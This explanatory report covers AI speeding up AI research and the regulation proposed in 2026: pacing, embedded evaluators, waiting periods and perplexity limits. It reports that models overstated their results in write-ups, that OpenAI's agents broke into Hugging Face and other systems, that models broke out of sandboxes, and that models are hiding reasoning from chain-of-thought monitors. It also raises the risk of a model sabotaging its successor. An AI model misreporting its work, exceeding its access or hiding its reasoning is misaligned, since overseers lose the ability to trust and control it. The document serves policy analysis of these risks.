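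TasteVal gives the model its problem, so it doesn't test the choice of what to study, where models look weaker. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for researchers' agreement with each other. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models propose research from the literature available in 2025 and compared the proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. Both tests count agreement with human researchers as success, so they could miss a good idea that people had overlooked.

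### Why AI still fails at some research

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October, Epoch AI gave models the harder task of inventing a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the problem, even though they already knew of the human method.

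In July, Kirgis and colleagues reported a similar failure in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents two research questions that other scientists had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but those scientists rejected both of the resulting papers.

These failures are compatible with the speed-up at Anthropic because the studies measure different kinds of work. METR's index and TasteVal both use tasks with a clear measure of success, so a model can make many small changes and keep the ones that help. OpenAI's agents mostly work on pieces of a project that a person has planned. Epoch AI asked for a new method, and Kirgis and colleagues asked for a whole piece of research that experts would accept.

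Jaffe and Sherburn's data suggest that AI can speed up research without inventing much. They had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' final submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was new to the literature, nor did any of the human experts' submissions. Most of the experts combined known techniques, which is also how the more efficient AI runs usually succeeded. A company can therefore make a lot of progress with agents that test and combine existing ideas, as long as people supply new ones when those run out.

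How long this can continue is much less certain. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model, which moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They also call this a naive extrapolation, because it assumes that judgement improves as fast in frontier research as it does on small tasks with one chip. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That makes a sudden stop less likely, but it does not show that each speed-up will produce a larger one.

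### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. As Cotra explains it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the increase, rather than growth in computing power.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private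 report.

METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but the public wording suggested that Anthropic was clearly below its threshold when its own staff were unsure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe and thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

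At the start of November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, the company stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

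Under the policy, an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one, but Anthropic's wording leaves open whether the doubling has already happened. Cotra thinks it has, based on METR's findings. Anthropic's caution is defensible, since METR's central estimate is slightly below two and covers only well-specified tasks. Outsiders can't tell who is right while most of the key evidence remains secret. Any government that tried to enforce the speed limits on AI-built AI that Amodei now proposes would face the same problem.

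## What does Anthropic's chief executive want governments to require?

Amodei made his requests in three essays between June and November 2026, and they grew stricter each time. In June he wanted independent tests of the most powerful models and wanted governments to have the power to block dangerous releases. By the end of November he also wanted rules for what companies do with a model before releasing it, including a limit on how soon they may use it to build the next one.

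### June: testing models like aircraft

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June, Amodei again compared AI with cars and aeroplanes, as he had in 2023. He proposed regulating it on the model of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft. President Trump had already signed an executive order giving the government a larger role in AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted the order to go further and make testing mandatory.

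Under Amodei's plan, a qualified outside tester would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. It would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Amodei wanted to limit this power to the four dangers and protect it from political favouritism.

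Anthropic published a more detailed framework with the essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would cover developers that use more than 10^25 calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The financial condition would exempt small companies, which is relevant to the criticism that such rules favour large ones. Anthropic expects the computing power needed for a dangerous model to fall, so it proposed reviewing the thresholds every year and eventually basing them on what a model can do.

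These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and tell the agency about serious incidents within 15 days. They would have to hire an independent evaluator within six months after the law took effect. Anthropic suggested a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that developers couldn't pick the most lenient one. A company that made false statements could face civil penalties.

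Amodei also wrote that he had asked only for transparency in 2025 because the risks were still unclear, and a detailed law could have burdened companies while missing the real dangers. The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview convinced him that the risks had become clear. His explanation fits his requests of 2024 and 2025 better than his Senate testimony of July 2023, when he had already asked for mandatory tests before release.

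A month later, the attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in the June plan. The government's power to block applied to a model's release, but most of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, makes the same point about outside testing in general in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the July incident because the problem arose much earlier. It also warns that a misaligned model could sabotage its successor while both are still inside the company. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the July incident supports its argument.

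### September: putting evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which followed on 12 September, Amodei asked for *pacing*: deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of *embedded evaluators*, outside safety assessors, lasting access like that of its own employees.
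2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked. Some agreements of this kind are legally difficult for competitors, so governments would have to help.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

The first step is to place evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei committed Anthropic to it immediately and asked governments to require it of the other companies. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He considers this step the key to verifying any slowdown. Without someone inside, a company could claim to have kept a new model out of its research, and nobody else would know whether that was true.

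He cites banking as a precedent. Regulators place supervisors inside some large banks, where they work alongside the staff and see the bank's daily operations, so they depend less on what the bank chooses to report.

The AI blogger SE Gyges thinks the comparison fails. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR, the evaluator Amodei had named as an example, has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its regulator. Gyges also considers METR too close to the industry. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees.

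### How has Anthropic's arrangement worked?

On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR had started work under the new arrangement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove sensitive information in predefined categories, and it decides what belongs in those categories. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early talks with Hugging Face.

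METR's reviews from that autumn show how much the terms of access matter. On 20 October METR published a review that it had agreed to before the new arrangement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it removed nothing.

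METR saw far more for its November assessment of AI's role in Anthropic's research than it had for its earlier, lighter review, and this time Anthropic redacted heavily. Anthropic's right to remove any non-public information appeared broader than the one it had described in October. The lighter review probably contained little that a competitor could use. If so, the conflict will recur, because evaluators with deeper access will base more of their conclusions on facts the company wants to keep secret.

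Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about METR's assessment. In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

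The access has still been useful because it let METR check Anthropic's public risk report against the private version. But Gyges is right about authority. METR can publish an unwelcome judgement but can't make Anthropic change anything, and Anthropic could end the arrangement.

Access also doesn't guarantee a good evaluation. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told a conference in October that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare, and that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it. OpenAI's follow-up to the July attack suggests this effect can be very large.

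Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and keep them independent.

### November: five principles for a law

In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 30 November, Amodei outlined a US law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and pacing.

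The first element would require companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model whenever they start training it or using it internally. The assessments would have to cover alignment, security and monitoring, and companies would have to disclose serious incidents publicly. In June, Anthropic had proposed reports at least every six months, whereas the new duty would apply at the points where the danger may change. OpenAI would have had to assess its research model when it began using it, even if it never planned to release it.

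Under the second element, government agencies or government-licensed private organisations would also test the models. The third would require every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, who would judge whether its safety practices are adequate and check that they work as described. A company could then no longer withdraw the evaluators' access when it liked, which would answer part of Gyges's objection.

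The main sanction Amodei proposes is letting the government block companies' plans for AI models. In June he wanted it to have the power to stop a release, and he now also wants it to be able to stop a company from training a frontier model or using one internally if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Officials would have to follow a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

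Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, doubts that any procedure can prevent disputes. He argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the science of risk assessment is too weak for officials to avoid contested judgements. He still supports the power because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

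The fifth element is pacing. According to Lifland, Amodei favours blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain *capability thresholds*, or levels of measured ability, unless safety and security have improved to match. For example, a law might set a threshold at the ability to break into a well-defended company without help. If a model reached it, the developer would have to show that the model could not escape or attack outsiders, or the government could stop the work.

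Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips and running time more easily than they can judge whether a safeguard is good enough. But a cap would restrict even a company that had made its models much safer, while Amodei's thresholds would reward that company by letting it continue.

Amodei also changed his position on state laws. In June Anthropic had accepted *preemption*, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, as long as the federal rules were at least as strict. It wanted the override to be narrow, leaving states in control of matters outside the safety functions covered by the federal law, such as child safety, according to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's summary of its June framework. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*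 that in November Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", which would let states set stricter rules in most areas, including frontier safety.

Amodei also wanted to keep existing liability law. In passages that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits if it causes harm by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him about both state laws and liability.

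### The 60- to 90-day wait

The fourth and most unusual element concerns recursive self-improvement, which Amodei treats as a spectrum. At one end, AI companies have for years used models to write code that filters training data. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next one, without any human involvement or understanding. Amodei calls this extreme "full RSI". He thinks AI can't do it yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to try.

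To limit it, he proposes a waiting period after a company develops a significantly more capable frontier model. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, the company could not use that model to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

A company that finished such a model on 1 January 2027 could not use it to help build a successor until 2 March under a 60-day wait, or 1 April under a 90-day wait. Until then, the new model could not write the successor's training code or design experiments to improve it. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a much shorter wait, which would let the company in this example start on 15 January.

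The restriction covers only work on capabilities. The company could still test the new model, use it for safety research and, if it met the other rules, sell it. Its researchers could also keep working on the successor using the previous model. The wait would delay them little if the two models were nearly as good as each other and much more if the new one were far better, so the rule would slow a company most when AI was improving fastest.

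The wait also doesn't require people to stay involved afterwards, so it wouldn't stop the model from building its successor alone from 2 March or 1 April. It gives people time to find problems first, but to act on them they would need another power, such as the agency's right to extend the wait or the government's right to block training.

Enforcement would be difficult in at least two ways. A company could release a series of small improvements and argue that none made the model *significantly* more capable. It could also describe work on capabilities as safety research, since the two overlap. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. An embedded evaluator could check which model the researchers had used, but would often have to judge what the work was for.

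Lifland's group modelled the effect, generously assuming that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. In the median result, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The second delay is probably longer because the wait applies again to each new generation of models. Lifland stresses that both figures are very uncertain. He considers the wait a good first step but wants it to be longer.

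### What would the extra time buy?

Amodei's case for slowing down depends on what people would do with the time. He thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because there was no good use for the time. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. He wrote in September that slowing down to study those risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

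Current models show the failures that matter, so researchers can study those failures directly. For example, they can repeat Anthropic's experiment with flawed training exercises, change the training and see whether the model still breaks out of its sandbox. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies used that time to improve alignment. The extra time would also let the public debate for longer how society should use AI.

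This is a strong argument for slowing down now, but a weaker one against having slowed down in 2023. The open letter that year also called for using the pause to develop shared safety protocols, outside audits and new regulators, none of which required models that could hack. Amodei told the Senate the same year that the science of testing AI was in its infancy, so more time for testing could have been useful even then.

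He wants a year or two of extra time, but his most specific rule, the waiting period, would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, according to Lifland's estimate. The rest would have to come from a longer wait, capability thresholds or agreements between companies and governments.

Even if companies had enough time, regulators have no agreed test for whether they used it well. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to score well. A company could therefore wait 90 days, report better scores and still have a model that is just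 as dangerous.

Under Amodei's proposals, outside evaluators would confirm that companies had taken enough time to make their models safe, and an agency could extend the wait if it was not satisfied. This settles who decides, and it is better than letting each company judge itself. But the evaluators and the agency would lack reliable measurements, as the companies do.

Some critics conclude that slowing down is not enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the US lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to seek an international agreement. If China refused, he would have the US resume development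 as slowly as it could without losing.

Amodei still rejects a pause. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that the US has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Amodei is confident that the right choices can make the risks "very small", though Mowshowitz objects that he asserts this more than he argues for it. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Because the same measurements are missing, it is hard to say who is right about the risks, or what would convince Anthropic that it had to stop.

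Cotra proposes making the evidence about risk public, because researchers can't develop safety standards from judgements they can't inspect. Anthropic's redactions make that harder by withholding evidence that other researchers could use to work out what a regulator should measure.

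## What do OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk ask for?

OpenAI also wants US law to require outside testing of frontier models, but it has not asked for Amodei's main sanction, a government power to block them. In November its leaders called for limits on how capable AI may become but did not propose who should enforce them. Hassabis, Suleyman and Musk have given much less detail, and some of their statements endorse a general direction without proposing specific measures.

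### OpenAI's request to Congress

On 9 September, three days before Amodei's first essay on pacing, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked Congress to make safety rules compulsory. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, by Shah, also links the request to the cases in which AI agents had got into outside systems during tests.

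Lehane wants rules that depend on what a model can do and apply only to the few well-funded laboratories that build the most capable models. His proposals include common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reporting and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. He doesn't say how the law would identify these laboratories, whereas in June Anthropic had proposed figures for computation, revenue and research spending.

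Most of the detail comes from OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a June plan that Lehane's post builds on. Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that already tests models by agreement with developers, would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. An independent auditor would check every year whether each large developer was following the safety rules. CAISI-certified assessors would also periodically examine the developer's technical work, including powerful models used only internally. These examinations could have covered the research model behind most of the July attack.

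CAISI could recommend changes to a model, but the developer would decide whether to release it and would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline because it had too few staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. Companies that broke their reporting and safety duties would face enforceable consequences. Still, the proposal is far weaker than the licensing agency Altman proposed in 2023, and is consistent with his 2025 remark that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous".

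In his post, Lehane says he wants governments to agree on when development should slow or stop, but he does not say who could order a company to do so.

In September Lehane asked for stricter incident reporting than OpenAI had in June. The June plan covered serious incidents involving deployed models, so a company could have argued that an attack by an unreleased research model didn't count. Lehane wanted developers to promptly notify, in writing, any organisation whose security their models had broken through during development or testing, if the models had reached or damaged protected systems or information.

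A rule requiring notice helps only if the company knows what its agents have done. OpenAI took until 20 July to connect its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face, and about three months to discover the Australian Medicare breach. Lehane's request for compulsory monitoring may therefore matter more than the notice requirement.

The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argues that a well-resourced laboratory already does everything on his list. That is mostly fair for testing and monitoring, but not for measuring self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of the June plan of the same name, points out that the plan's main requirements rely on methods that don't exist yet, including measures of self-improvement and loss of control. There is also no pool of certified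 assessors. METR's work at Anthropic illustrates the difficulty, since its estimate of the acceleration depended heavily on the method of analysis.

OpenAI wants a comprehensive federal law to override state laws on the same frontier risks, though it supports several of those state laws until Congress acts. This is closer to Anthropic's position in June than to Amodei's in November.

### What Altman means by pacing

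Altman supports pacing, and OpenAI has promised to admit embedded evaluators. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI progress will remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". His reason was that monitoring and safety cases have significant costs, and he wrote that pacing "will be well worth this cost". A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

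In these remarks, the slowdown is mainly a side effect of doing the safety work. A company that found a quicker way to monitor its models could speed up again. Amodei's waiting period, by contrast, would hold a company back for 60 to 90 days even if it finished its safety checks in a week.

### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

OpenAI's November post, *People must remain in control of the future*, starts from the belief that AI should give people more power to act and leave them in control. Altman and Brockman treat this belief as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far it may surpass people.

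They don't think alignment alone would be enough to keep humans in control. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Suppose an aligned system recommended rebuilding a country's power grid in a way no engineer could follow. People could accept or refuse the advice but not judge it, and after enough decisions like this their control would be mostly formal.

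Altman and Brockman propose two principles:

1. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people's own abilities grow.
2. Before going past each capability threshold, a developer should have to demonstrate that its safeguards are sufficient.

They want the first threshold to depend on whether developers can still reliably monitor what a model is doing. That threshold could start to constrain developers quite soon. Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The company tries not to reward or penalise this reasoning during training, so the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there.

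OpenAI's tests suggest that the method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing it down. Pachocki hopes to improve the method and combine it with tools that read a model's internal activity. But he wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

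If companies applied the monitoring test strictly, some might already be close to failing it. A lot depends on who decides whether they have passed. Pachocki wanted compulsory "safety bars" and suggested that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. Altman and Brockman adopt none of these options. Constantin and Faisal point out that Altman and Brockman give no number for the first limit, name no timetable or enforcer, and don't ask for legislation. They leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

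Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online education, reads OpenAI's proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He is right that the proposal doesn't set a limit, and companies that agree on one among themselves could also agree to raise it. But the second principle would put the burden of proof on the developer. Under current US law, a company can generally train a more capable model without first showing anyone that it can monitor that model.

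OpenAI didn't ask for legislation this time, but it hasn't necessarily changed its mind since September. Lehane had already written that industry standards should complement federal law rather than replace it. But the law OpenAI wants would let officials test models without the power to block them, and no law would enforce the limits on capability that it also wants.

Even a private agreement might need legal help from governments, as Amodei acknowledged about his own plan. In its June plan, OpenAI asked for legal certainty so that developers could work together on safety, for example by sharing threat information and testing methods. A joint cap on capability would go much further than this kind of cooperation.

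### How perplexity works

Companies would need a common scale to agree on thresholds. OpenAI prefers *perplexity*, which measures how accurately a model predicts text. Altman and Brockman call it the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" and would use other tests alongside it. The company's chief scientist made the case in an article on 22 November, eight days before Altman and Brockman's post. Altman called the article the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

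A language model begins its training, in a stage called pretraining, by learning to predict the next word-piece, or token, in a huge collection of text. To measure perplexity, researchers give the model text that it did not see in training and record the probability it assigned to each word-piece that actually came next. They take the negative logarithm of each probability, average the results and take the exponential of that average:

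perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

For example, suppose a model gives the four correct word-pieces in a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The negative logarithms are about 0.693, 1.386, 0.693 and 1.386, which average 1.04. The perplexity is the exponential of that average, about 2.83, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely options each time. A perfect predictor would score 1. Because lower scores are better, a limit on AI capability would be set as a minimum perplexity.

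OpenAI reports the average before the last step, 1.04 in this example, which researchers call log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss. According to *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026), OpenAI tested its models on its internal source code, and GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, that is a perplexity of about 2.7.

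We can expect such a simple score to track intelligence because prediction can require understanding. For instance, working out what an unfamiliar program is for helps in predicting its next line. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that other training methods mostly make use of the intelligence a model gains from learning to predict.

Perplexity also has an advantage over the cap on computing power that Lifland favours. If researchers find a way to train a better model with the same chips, perplexity may reflect the improvement, but a cap on computing power will not. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus makes roughly this point in a comment included in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), but is unsure whether perplexity is the right measure for pacing. Cotra calls perplexity a natural metric to track and build limits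 around.

### Can perplexity show how dangerous a model is?

OpenAI's own figures cast doubt on a perplexity limit. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but have similar perplexity scores. In *Don't Worry About the Vase*, Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining, including training models to reason. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed almost all of that progress.

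The scores started improving again with GPT-5.3, and there is a large gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Perplexity may therefore be more informative about the newest models than it was about earlier ones. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and OpenAI admits that it had little test text.

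For the July attack, a score taken after pretraining would not have reflected any later training that taught the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It also would not have reflected the instructions and software around the model, which greatly affected how often it attacked.

Comparing different companies' models is difficult too, partly because the companies divide text into word-pieces differently. In the example above, the model gave the whole text a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 1 in 64. If another company's model gave the text the same probability but divided it into two pieces instead of four, its perplexity would be 8 instead of 2.83, although it predicted the text equally well. Averaging over characters instead of word-pieces would solve this particular problem.

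Perplexity scores would still depend on the test text. A model trained mostly on code will score better on source code than on medical records, and OpenAI has published scores for source code only. Using private code reduces the chance that a model has already seen the test text, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the scores. Embedded evaluators might solve this by keeping a secret collection of texts and testing every company's models on it. According to Faisal, Pachocki himself accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture the gains from chain-of-thought reasoning.

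Perplexity is also hard to use for applying OpenAI's first principle, which limits AI relative to people. It can rank two models, but people don't assign a probability to every possible next word-piece, so there is no obvious human score to compare the models with.

Even if scores were perfectly comparable, a regulator could not tell from a record score whether a new model had a dangerous ability, such as being able to break into a bank. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of danger from superintelligence, commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. The measure is probably most useful as an early warning. Developers can calculate it during pretraining, before they turn a model into an agent, and an unusually good score could trigger direct tests of what the model can do. For that purpose, each company would only need to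 compare its models with its own earlier ones, and Mowshowitz wants companies to publish that comparison first.

### Hassabis, Suleyman, Musk and the European executives

Hassabis has been more specific about testing than about limits. His July plan, like those of Altman and Amodei, included independent testing, but his statement on 30 November was much more general. He endorsed Burnham's proposal for a global pact and said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right". In their Axios column, VandeHei and Allen count Google DeepMind among the companies that pleaded for strict limits that day. This overstates what Hassabis said, since the pact's single principle, that people must always control AI, doesn't limit what companies build.

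Suleyman says "there is no path forward without regulation", but he doesn't specify in that statement which regulation he wants. In September Microsoft published a code of conduct meant to keep its AI "subordinate and always in service of people". The code is for the company's own models, so it is not a substitute for the regulation he considers necessary.

Musk's position is the least clear. In 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a pause. In September 2026 he and Hassabis backed the direction of Amodei's essay, according to VandeHei and Allen. Supporting that direction doesn't commit Musk to letting outside evaluators into his company or giving officials the power to block its models.

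Two executives who run European operations spoke at a London conference later that month. Forsdick (2026) reports in *‘Our industry sees the risks and is concerned’* that one of them, Pip White of Anthropic, called slowing the technology important but thought it would work only with regulation and enforcement across countries. Her position is close to Amodei's, but she stresses international enforcement more.

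Samer Abu-Ltaif, Microsoft's president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, called regulation a prerequisite for responsible innovation. He also worried that regulators in different countries were creating a patchwork of rules, sometimes out of fear. Fortune's headline presents both executives as joining calls for a slowdown, but the remarks Fortune quotes from Abu-Ltaif are about consistent rules, not speed.

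### How the requests compare

| Caller | Request | Enforcer | Trigger | New law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic (November) | Risk assessments, outside tests, embedded evaluators, a 60- to 90-day wait before a new model helps build its successor, and pacing | US government, with power to block training, internal use or release | Training or internal use of a frontier model; a significant gain in capability; capability thresholds | Yes |
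| Lehane, OpenAI (September, with the June plan) | Compulsory tests, independent assessments, monitoring, incident reports and shared measures of self-improvement | CAISI, auditors and certified assessors, without power to block a release | Release of a highly capable model; regular audits and assessments; serious incidents | Yes |
| Altman and Brockman, OpenAI (November) | Evolving limits on AI relative to people, and proof of safeguards | Not specified | Each capability threshold, starting with whether developers can monitor the model | Not requested |
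| Hassabis, Google DeepMind (November) | Endorsed a global pact to keep AI under human control | Not specified | Not specified | International agreement; no specific law requested |
| Suleyman, Microsoft | Regulation, without details | Not specified | Not specified | Implied |
| Musk | Endorsed only the direction of Amodei's September essay | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| White, Anthropic | Slower development under international regulation | Governments, across borders | Not specified | Implied, in several countries |
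| Abu-Ltaif, Microsoft | Regulation that is consistent between countries | National regulators, in coordination | Not specified | Implied |

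## What do AI researchers and laboratory employees ask for?

Six weeks before Amodei published his first essay on pacing, employees of the leading AI companies asked for a way to slow AI down. Some researchers have since gone further and want companies to stop part of their work now. Others think the warnings are exaggerated or draw attention away from problems people already know how to fix.

### The *Pacing the Frontier* letter

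An open letter from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta appeared on pacingthefrontier.com on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list of signatories that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) made that day, shows 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The total later passed 1,300. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* lists signatories including Amodei, Pachocki and Sutskever, who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence.

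The letter, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reprinted, warns that companies may be close to automating AI research. AI capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Industry, governments and society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

The employees want the US government to help develop ways to verify a slowdown. If OpenAI offered to delay a training run provided Anthropic did the same, neither could currently be sure that the other had kept its word, so both would have a reason to carry on.

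The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* points out that the letter's signatories ask for the option to slow AI later and don't call for using it now. This probably helps explain why Amodei could sign the letter and why OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, as Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

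### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September he resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies on X of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

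According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. Anthropic's staff had, he said, but they were racing to build superintelligence first because they trusted no rival to do it as responsibly. He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears in public.

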